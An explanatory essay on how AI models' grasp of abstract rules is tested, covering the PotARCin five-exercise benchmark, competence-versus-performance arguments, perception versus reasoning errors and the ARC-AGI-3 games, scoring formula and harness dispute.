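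The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people make them. Their argument is about the difference between human and model errors, so it depends on that rate.

In another test, models produced an example and later judged it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks. A model can therefore be consistent but often wrong, as would happen if it misunderstood the concept the same way each time.

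### Five uses of an ARC rule

*PotARCin*, a benchmark from September 2026, applies the same idea to the rules of ARC puzzles. It covers the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, the researchers have a generator, a program that makes new examples, and a verifier, a program that carries out the intended rule and can therefore check any answer. The model sees the usual demonstrations and has to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

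| Exercise | What the model has to do | In the sliding puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program for the rule | Write code that slides the red piece to the blue one |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule | Reject a pair in which the red piece breaks apart |
| Constrained generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a new starting grid and its result |
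| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Put a stray red cell back |
| Inversion | Find a starting grid that leads to a given result | Move the red piece back from the blue one |

Writing a program is more demanding than inversion, because a program has to work on the task's own examples, about 250 stored ones and 50 new ones, while an inversion has to work on only one grid. In constrained generation and inversion, models often chose the simplest example that would pass. In the sliding puzzle, that could be a straight bar one cell away from the blue square, which a solver using the line-by-line rule could also draw.

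Classification and editing need pairs that break the rule without being obviously wrong. The researchers made them in five ways:

- they matched a starting grid with the result of a different one;
- they took a pair from another task with a similar rule;
- they used wrong answers that people had given in *H-ARC*;
- they removed a step from the verifier and ran what was left;
- they recoloured a patch of connected cells in a valid pair.

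The verifier confirmed that each pair broke the intended rule. Some pairs may still fit a different rule that also explains the demonstrations, so a model can lose marks in classification for a reasonable answer.

Of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the standard task of drawing the answer grid, with scores of 84% to 89%. All five models did much worse when they had to pass all five exercises on the same puzzle:

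| Model | Standard task | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 88.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 71.5% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 83.8% | 77.2% | 84.0% | 85.1% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 64.6% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
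| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 63.5% | 71.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 38.6% |

Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on the standard task but were more than 20 points apart on all five exercises. Kimi scored lowest on the standard task, but it did better on every exercise than on that task and matched Claude overall. The standard score evidently does not reflect some differences in what models can do with a rule.

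Programs usually failed because they carried out the wrong rule. About 84% of the failed programs ran but returned a wrong grid, and most of the rest crashed. But whether a program has the right rule depends on how widely the rule should apply. In one task, each row of a 3 × 3 grid contains one grey cell, whose position decides the colour of the whole row. An older generator, which extends many tasks to new cases, applies this one to wider grids by dividing them into three regions, a rule that nobody could infer from the demonstrations. Accuracy fell to about 3% when the researchers tested the models' programs on that generator's examples, but they didn't count this against the models.

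### Joint scoring lowers the result by itself

A model that passes each exercise 90% of the time will pass all five much less often, even if its failures are random slips:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59
```

The calculation assumes that the results of the five exercises are independent. If the model always failed on the same puzzles, it would pass all five exercises 90% of the time. *PotARCin* therefore multiplies each model's five scores together to get the pass rate that independent failures would produce. That rate is 40.0% for Gemini and 34.0% for GPT-5.4, but they actually passed all five exercises 58.2% and 46.6% of the time. The other three models also did better than their baselines. This is to be expected if some puzzles are harder than others, so the fall from 89% to 58% is not in itself a sign that Gemini's understanding is patchy.

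The researchers then tested whether five different exercises expose more failures than five attempts at the same one. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every exercise and repeated each exercise ten times. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different exercises, compared with 20.2% of trials with the same exercise done five times. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on one exercise, constrained generation. Without it, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

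Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of these failures. GPT-5.4's results also vary between runs. It passed all five exercises on 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. The 20 puzzles favour GPT-5.4, which had already passed every exercise on them, so the comparison can't show whether different exercises would reveal more on puzzles where its grasp of the rule is weaker.

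On those 20 puzzles, GPT-5.4's original programs kept working on up to 10,000 additional examples. When it wrote each program, it had evidently found the intended rule or one that gives the same results. Yet on 15 of the 20 it failed at least one exercise in ten rounds. It may have found a different rule in some of the new conversations, or found the right one and misapplied it.

### When a model contradicts its own program

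The benchmark also compares each model's program with its other answers. Correct programs agreed with 99% of the models' right answers but only 21% of their wrong ones. *PotARCin* presents this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly.

The 21% figure is less striking than it looks, because a correct program and a wrong answer will almost always disagree. The overall error rate when a model had a correct program is more useful. Based on the published counts, the five models together misjudged 7% of the individual pairs in classification in those cases, and got 16% of their invented pairs and 10% of their inversions wrong. A model that could write the rule as a program could usually use it in other ways, but not reliably.

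A program counted as correct if it passed the puzzle's demonstrations and test grid, so it could still fail on a new grid. Among the wrong inversions, 65% of GPT-5.4's and 73% of Gemini's agreed with the model's own program. In these cases the models seem to have used the same slightly wrong rule for both the program and the inversion, and that rule would have earned full marks on the standard ARC test.

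### New puzzles and the missing human scores

The 400 training tasks have been public for years, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly trained Claude Opus 4.6 and o3 on them. The researchers therefore wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC. On these, the models passed all five exercises only 1% to 8% of the time. Their scores on the standard task also fell, from 87.6% to 64% for Claude and from 84.2% to 31% for GPT-5.4.

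Part of the drop may come from the loss of familiar puzzles, but the researchers also estimate that P-ARC is harder than ARC-AGI-1. A model that scores low on each exercise will almost inevitably pass all five very rarely. Claude passed all five P-ARC exercises 8% of the time, compared with the 1.6% expected if its failures had been independent.

Models had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers made by people. They accepted between 8% and 31% of these on the old puzzles and between 47% and 71% on the new ones. Some of the new wrong answers came from team members who had tried the puzzles, but the puzzles' designers made others on purpose. In classification on P-ARC, Gemini scored 19% and MiniMax 14%, about the same as the 16% a model would get by answering "invalid" every time without looking at the puzzle. The other three models scored between 25% and 36%.

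To save money, the researchers ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort, but gave Claude a large thinking budget. Higher settings might reduce slips, which have a larger effect under joint scoring. Newer models may also do better, since Claude Opus 5 has scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The benchmark has no human scores on the five exercises. The team didn't run a formal study. They showed each new puzzle to at least one colleague, usually two or three, and kept it if at least one drew the right grid. Many people who can solve ARC puzzles couldn't write a Python program for the rule, so a fair comparison would ask them to explain the rule in words instead and give them the other four exercises on screen. People might do far better than the models, but they would also make slips, and their chance of making at least one would grow over five exercises, as it does for the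 models.

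## When does a low score or an unhuman method count against a model?

A solver can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they expected them to stay in the air, but in experiments they stared longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface, apparently surprised. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, concludes that babies know about gravity but have too little control over their hands to show it. He wants researchers to take the same care before deciding that an AI model's mistake reveals a missing ability.

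### Fair tests for people and machines

Giving the machine a human limitation can make a comparison fairer. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, sometimes label a cat as a dog after changes too small for people to see. Classifiers read exact pixel values, whereas the human eye blurs fine detail. When researchers passed pictures through a model of the retina before classifying them, the changes that still caused errors also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw the picture briefly.

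Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. Some classifiers label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list that doesn't include "stripes". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and models. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy fell gradually on the same pieces, but the experimenters had found those pieces by testing people. When other researchers found pieces by testing classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply too, so the gradual fall in the first test may not reflect a basic difference in how people and classifiers see.

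By this reasoning, a table of digits may be a fairer ARC test for a language model than a picture. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that even a five-year-old benefits from 500 million years of evolution in visual processing. They ask whether ARC, by leaving out language to be fair to people, has become unfair to language models. But besides removing an obstacle, the digits let a model use the lower-digit rule, which nobody could apply to the picture.

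A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Firestone sees a parallel in a 2018 study of nine image-recognition networks. They easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people need six examples, but the best network was no better than chance after a million. Eyesight and answer format can't explain this failure, so it is good evidence that those networks lacked the ability. It is weak evidence about today's vision-language models, which have a different design.

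### Extra task demands

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use "task demand" to mean a challenge separate from the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while word problems add a task demand because they also require reading. Hu and Frank predicted that added demands would hurt weaker models more, just as they hurt younger children more, and tested this on 13 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

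In one test, Hu and Frank had the models complete digit matrices devised by Webb and colleagues. They either had the model write the missing digits or compared the probabilities it assigned to a set of possible answers. A model can assign the right answer a higher probability than the other options and still be more likely to write something else. The models generally scored higher when the options were compared, and in most model families the gap between the two methods was smaller for larger models.

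Guessing may explain part of that gap. With eight options, a model that can't work out the rule still gets 12.5% right on average by guessing, but almost nothing right when it has to write the answer. The gap would then be large in the weakest models even if they had no hidden ability.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because both versions have two options. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and asked which was more correct. They also checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. Models usually did better by the second measure, and the gap was again larger for smaller models, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

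ARC makes a heavy demand of this kind because the solver has to build a whole grid. This is probably one reason o3 sometimes stated the intended rule for a ConceptARC image but produced the wrong grid. A multiple-choice version would remove the demand, but it could introduce the flaw that undermined RAVEN, where the answer could be found from the options alone.

### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

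Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, argue that models do badly on ARC-style puzzles mainly because they misperceive the pictures. They tested the same puzzles in two ways. In the usual way, the model saw all the pictures and answered. In the other, a model first described each picture in words without seeing the rest, and the model solving the puzzle then received both the pictures and the descriptions.

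The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. Bongard-LOGO has Bongard problems with computer-drawn shapes, and the solver has to say which side a new picture belongs to, so random guessing would score 50%. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects are present when a board lights up and has to predict whether it will light up for other objects.

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and its own descriptions |
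|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, improved its ACRE score to 82.5% when it received GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures instead of its own. GPT-4o scored 93% without descriptions, so most of the difference between the two models came from how well they perceived the pictures.

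The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

| Sample | Condition | Errors of seeing | Errors of reasoning | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 puzzles | pictures only | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| | with descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 puzzles | pictures only | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| | with descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 |
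| ACRE, 50 puzzles | pictures only | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| | with descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 |

With pictures only, perception errors made up 84% to 89% of all errors. This share overstates how much improving perception would help, because a model that misreads a picture might have failed to find the rule anyway. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions reduced perception errors by 15, but correct answers rose by only 7 and reasoning errors rose by 8. Evidently, many of the puzzles that GPT-4o had misread were also too hard for it to solve once it had the descriptions.

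*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It counts how many of a model's failures are fixed by giving it better visual information while it still does its own reasoning, and how many are fixed by having a stronger model reason from what the first model saw. Some failures may fall into both groups and others into neither.

Wang and colleagues present their results as an explanation of the gap between people and models, but they didn't test people. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were old models by December 2025, so the percentages don't apply to current ones.

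### Does a description do part of the abstraction?

Wang and colleagues argue that the descriptions can't have made the reasoning easier. The model describes each picture separately, so it can't mention a rule that can be seen only by comparing pictures. They therefore attribute the whole gain from a model's own descriptions to better perception.

But their prompts told the model to attend to features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In the sliding puzzle, such a prompt might produce the description "a red corner piece to the right of a blue square". The solver still has to discover that the piece moves, but the description has already grouped the three red cells, and a solver that relies on it is unlikely to find the line-by-line rule. In Lovett and Forbus's program for Raven's matrices, much of a problem's difficulty came from finding the right description.

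A description reveals more of the solution in some puzzles than in others. In ACRE, a solver given a list of the objects must still work out which of them makes the board light up, so the rise to 82.5% is fairly good evidence of a problem with visual perception. In a Bongard problem, the shared concept may be a property of the shapes themselves, such as symmetry, and a description that mentions that property contains the answer.

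*Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence that language can help with reasoning as well as perception. It adds language guidance to an ARC solver that otherwise treats the puzzles purely as images. The solver improves mainly on tasks that require inferring an abstract rule.

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested whether models can work out a new concept from one example and a few counterexamples. The pictures show animals that vary in shape, texture and pattern, as in this invented case:

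| Picture | Shape | Texture | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | cat | wood | stripes |
| Counterexample | dog | wood | spots |
| Counterexample | horse | glass | stripes |

If a single attribute defines the concept, it must be the cat shape, because each of the other two also appears in a counterexample. Many models failed to draw such conclusions even when the researchers supplied the correct attributes, so errors in perceiving the images can't explain those failures. The models had particular trouble when they had to combine several counterexamples.

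Even OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did substantially better when the prompt told them to consider shape, texture and pattern. They then scored 89% and 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues' prompts may have helped GPT-4o in the same way, by narrowing down the features that could matter.

The prompt that named the categories also told the models that one attribute defines the concept. Without that information, "wooden and striped" also fits the invented case, because neither counterexample is both wooden and striped. A solver using that rule would lose marks for accepting a wooden, striped dog, even though the answer is reasonable. This ambiguity in the test may explain part of the models' lower score without that prompt.

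Helping a model see a puzzle can easily turn into helping it with the rule. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) tested a model on one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus a briefing on what each object does and how the level works. The paper attributes the model's failure entirely to perception, but working out how a level works takes more than perception.

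To test whether a model needs help reading the grid or help picking out objects, a researcher could give it either a description in terms of objects or an exact list of cells and colours. If the list helped as much as the description, the model only needed help reading the grid. ConceptARC allows a rough version of this comparison because its tasks can also be presented as tables of digits, which give the colour of each cell. o3 solved far more of the tasks from digits than from images, so much of its trouble with images came from reading the cells. From digits, it could usually find a rule without anyone pointing out the objects, though not always the intended rule.

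Grouping cells into objects is an extra demand if the test is meant to measure only how well a solver finds rules in material it has already understood. But Chollet included the notion of an object in the core knowledge he expected ARC solvers to have already, so a solver that can't see objects lacks something he meant it to have.

### Other reasons for failure

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. They cite a study of deeply nested sentences in which people had instructions, practice and feedback, while the language models had none. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

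A model may also have too little computation to show what it can do. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

A third cause of low scores is interference inside the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering with that method, so its score on new sums stayed low until further training removed those answers.

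Anyone can excuse a failure by naming some extra demand, so the excuse needs to be tested. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as extra only if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. They think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out. A tester who can only observe behaviour can remove the demand and see whether the score rises, provided the new version doesn't give away the answer. If the score stays low after several such attempts, as it did for the networks that couldn't tell same from different, the model probably lacks the ability.

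### Methods unlike ours

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, leads people to dismiss a model's success because its method is unhuman. They argue that a model can add if its procedure works for any two numbers, even if no person uses that procedure. A table of memorised sums would not count, because it gives no answer for a sum it doesn't contain.

They consider the objection that human thought is the only reasonable standard, since it is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research but not as a requirement. If an ability were defined to include human methods, no experiment could show that a model has the ability while using a different method.

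In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect models to combine superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. They call an intelligence familiar if it resembles ours and strange if it doesn't. The resemblance can be outward, in what a system does, or inward, in how it does it. A model that matches people's ARC scores by doing arithmetic on row numbers would be outwardly familiar but inwardly strange.

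On one account, general intelligence is the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and it can't be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices. One bizarre mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and we don't conclude that they are unintelligent. For the same reason, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a model has the broad abilities that may come with such a score in people.

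This is a good argument about general intelligence, but it is a much weaker defense of narrower claims. If someone says that a model understands containment, a few odd failures on containment puzzles are direct evidence against that claim, once the tester has ruled out the puzzles' extra demands as the cause.

Gilestro goes further in *The Mimicry Trap*, arguing that critics who dismiss whatever a model does as imitation have defined intelligence so that no evidence could change their minds. He finds the same form of argument in Thomas Jefferson's response to Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African poet in Boston. Eighteen prominent citizens questioned her in 1772 and certified that she had written her poems, but Jefferson still treated the poems as imitation. Gilestro stresses that the two cases are not morally comparable.

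He also objects when critics discount a model's success because it learned from similar material, since nobody discounts an expert's knowledge for having come from books. That is fair for general knowledge, but the worry about public benchmarks is often that the model may have been trained on the test questions themselves. A teacher would likewise discount a student's mark if the student had seen the exam paper.

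The ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues set a standard that models could meet and often met, so the accusation doesn't fit it. A different risk is comparing models with people at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation". Beger and colleagues reduced this risk by using real human answers.

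### The case for human concepts

Beger and colleagues accept that unhuman reasoning can be desirable, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that AI systems will need human abstractions to generalise and to explain their reasoning in ways people can understand.

Mitchell gives a related reason in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She thinks we need to know how far a model's understanding matches ours to predict how its abilities will generalise in the human world. Someone who explains the sliding puzzle to a colleague expects the colleague to cope with new colours and shapes that weren't listed in advance. That expectation fails without warning for a model that uses the lower-digit rule.

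Even if a model's unhuman method never failed, a person checking its work would still have to follow the method. A procedure that deletes background cells and searches for the shortest repeating sequence is harder to follow than "take one copy of the pattern". This is a reason to want humanlike concepts in a model that works with people, but it doesn't show that a model without them can't solve the problem.

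### How far does the model's own rule reach?

The argument about generalisation can be tested by checking whether a model's own concepts work in as many new cases as the intended concepts. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to output the colour in the middle of a row. o3 stated that the answer is the element at position n/2 in a list of n elements, rounding down and counting from zero. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the values that appear least often.

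Both rules give 3 for the row `2 3 4`. If the row is `3 2 4`, o3's rule correctly gives 2, but Claude's still gives 3. Beger and colleagues graded o3's rule as intended, even though it is worded as a programmer might word it, and Claude's as unintended. In this case, their grades match how well each rule generalizes, which is the criterion Millière and Rathkopf recommend.

A row of three coloured shapes with uneven gaps is a harder case. Many people would probably call the second shape the middle one, wherever it lies. o3's rule picks whatever is at the centre of the row, which could be an empty cell. The human concept of "middle" covers both the second shape and the centre of the row, although a person might have to ask which meaning applies in the puzzle.

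An unhuman rule can also work in cases that people can't judge at a glance. A corrected version of Gemini's proxy for containment, whether an area connects to the edge of the grid, would determine what is inside a winding, maze-like outline.

To compare how well such rules generalize, researchers could take the puzzles on which a model gave the right grid but stated an unintended rule. For each puzzle, they would write new grids that follow the designers' rule but change features that shouldn't matter, such as colour numbers, thickness or spacing. People would attempt the new grids too, including those who had stated unintended rules. If the model did as well as people, its unusual wording would be no reason to deny that it had an abstract rule. If it failed where people succeeded, and could read and draw the new grids without trouble, the failures would be evidence that it lacked one.

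The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5.2's lower scores with punctuation marks may mean that some of its rules don't generalize far, or only that it had trouble reading the symbols. GPT-5.4 wrote programs that kept working on thousands of new examples, whatever concepts the programs were based on. But those examples came from generators that people wrote, so they varied only in ways people had thought of.

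## What does efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 show about a model's picture of its surroundings?

In the earlier ARC puzzles, solvers infer a rule from pairs of grids that a designer chose to illustrate it. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. Players have to gather their own evidence about what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things.

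The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns. The games draw on core knowledge, as the earlier puzzles do, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* also lists basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions like green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for its competition.

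Here is one level of a much smaller, invented game:

```
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟥⬛⬛⬛⬜⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛🟦⬛⬛
```

Each of four keys slides the red cell in one direction until something blocks it, and the level ends when red touches blue. Someone who knows this can win in two presses, right and then down. A newcomer has to press some keys to find out what they do, and may make several more presses trying to reach the white cell before guessing that blue is the goal.

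### Scoring by actions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of actions a model takes on a level with a human baseline, and squares the result:

```
level score = (human actions / model actions)²

10 human actions, 20 model actions:    (10 / 20)²  = 25%
10 human actions, 100 model actions:   (10 / 100)² = 1%
```

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human, so a model that finishes just within that limit earns 4% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. A model that finishes only the first level, using twice as many actions as a human, gets 1.7% for the whole game.

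When the benchmark came out, each level could earn at most 100%, and the baseline was the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two changes in April. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, which makes it less sensitive to luck, and a level can earn up to 115%. The higher cap lets a model make up for a slow level with fast ones. A model that earns 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game could take 23 actions on the last, where the baseline is 20, and still score 100% for the game. A perfect score therefore doesn't quite mean, as ARC Prize puts it, that the model matched the baseline on every level.

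A human-level score in ARC-AGI-3 means that the model did much better than the average person. At least two people solved each game in the benchmark, but nearly everyone failed on some games. Only two of 14 players finished the public game bp35. People who got stuck on a level don't count towards its baseline, so on the hardest levels a model is compared with the strongest players. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

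### What a low action count rules out

ARC-AGI-3's current scoring penalizes trial and error. In a 2025 competition on an early version of the benchmark, the top two entries tried as many moves as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination. The winner trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up built a map of the screens it had already seen. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. That competition ranked entries by the number of levels they completed and used action counts only to break ties. Under the current formula, a system that needs 1,000 actions where a person needs 50 would earn 0.25% for the level, provided ARC Prize didn't end the attempt before then.

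Luck is also an unlikely explanation for a high score. ARC Prize's threshold for accepting a level was that random play should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although some opening levels are easier. (Random play beats the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.)

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason and call tools without lowering its score. The invented game has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences of five presses. A model that can predict what each key does could check them all, in its reasoning or in code, and then play the best one. People don't lose points for thinking either, but their attempts typically lasted about seven minutes, which is too short to check a thousand sequences one by one.

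To search this way, though, a model must predict what the screen will look like after each press. Finishing a game in few actions is therefore good evidence that the model can predict the game's next state correctly, using an internal or written account of the rules. The action count doesn't show whether the player saw the solution at once or found it by considering hundreds of alternatives.

Unlike a static puzzle, a game also gives the player feedback. A solver with the wrong rule for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle may never find out. In a game, a player using the wrong rule will sooner or later make a wrong prediction and can then revise the rule. But an efficient player makes few moves, so it has few chances to test its rule.

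### From below 1% to 100%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that every leading model scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
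| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. That same month, ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 evidently require something that the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. ARC Prize accepts results from either of two harnesses, so some of that gap could come from the harness used.

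### The harness dispute

ARC Prize originally tested all models through the same simple harness, without tools, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of whoever built the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

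OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of cutting them off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

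The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%. These scores aren't comparable, because the 38.3% comes from the public games and the official score comes from the non-public games, which are harder. For the same reason, the effect of the settings should be measured from 13.3% rather than from the official 7.8%.

Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, are off limits, while general settings that any customer can use are fair as long as testers report them. ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of test. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts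 of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning helps a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has lost its earlier thinking must work the game out again before each move, and it does this better when it can think longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter even with no reasoning effort. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of earlier turns may matter more than the reasoning.

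Under the Standard harness, a model keeps only its notes from one move to the next. The test therefore measures both how well the model learns the rules and how well it can write them down for a reader who knows nothing else. ARC Prize's human players could remember earlier moves, so the adapter gives a fairer comparison with them. In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

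### The notes that Astra wrote

ARC Prize also read what Astra wrote while it played. It reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics stated as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. One note, from the game s5i5, begins `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` and records the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms. Astra also noted what each control did.

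Earlier models had a poorer understanding of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays together with the models' reasoning. The models sometimes worked out what a single action did but misunderstood how it fitted into the game, or mistook the game for one they already knew. Both scored below 0.5%.

A model's notes can be coherent but wrong, so we also need the action counts as evidence that Astra's notes were accurate. If a model writes that a key slides the red cell until something blocks it, the next press of that key tests the claim. A player whose notes were often wrong would waste moves, and Astra wasted few. Together, the notes and the efficient play are strong evidence that Astra had a largely correct predictive model of the rules, at least for the situations it met.

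A frame has 4,096 cells, far too many to list in a note of a few dozen characters. To play well from such a note, a model has to keep the few facts that decide what happens next, such as an orientation or a length, and drop the rest. This is abstraction in the ordinary sense, whatever process inside the model produced it.

In the Standard harness, notes may also affect how a model plays. A model might not have used the rule it stated for a ConceptARC puzzle, but it reads the notes it carries forward before making its next move. If the move depends on a note, the note is a representation in the sense used here. Testers could check this by changing a note between turns. If they changed the recorded length of a mechanism from 1 to 2 and Astra then moved as if it were 2, the note would be guiding its play. If Astra's moves didn't change, it would be working from the screen rather than the note.

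The notes don't show how the network itself represents the game. Chess players write "Nf3" for a knight's move, but that doesn't mean they think of the board as a string of letters. Astra might likewise use something more like a map to find the hub and then report the result in shorthand. The problem Anderson raised about mental images applies here too, because an internal map and an internal shorthand could both produce the same notes and moves.

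In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed the notes as vindication of his argument, made for almost a decade, that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He therefore had reason to read them generously, but he still called the robustness of the ability the key question and complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

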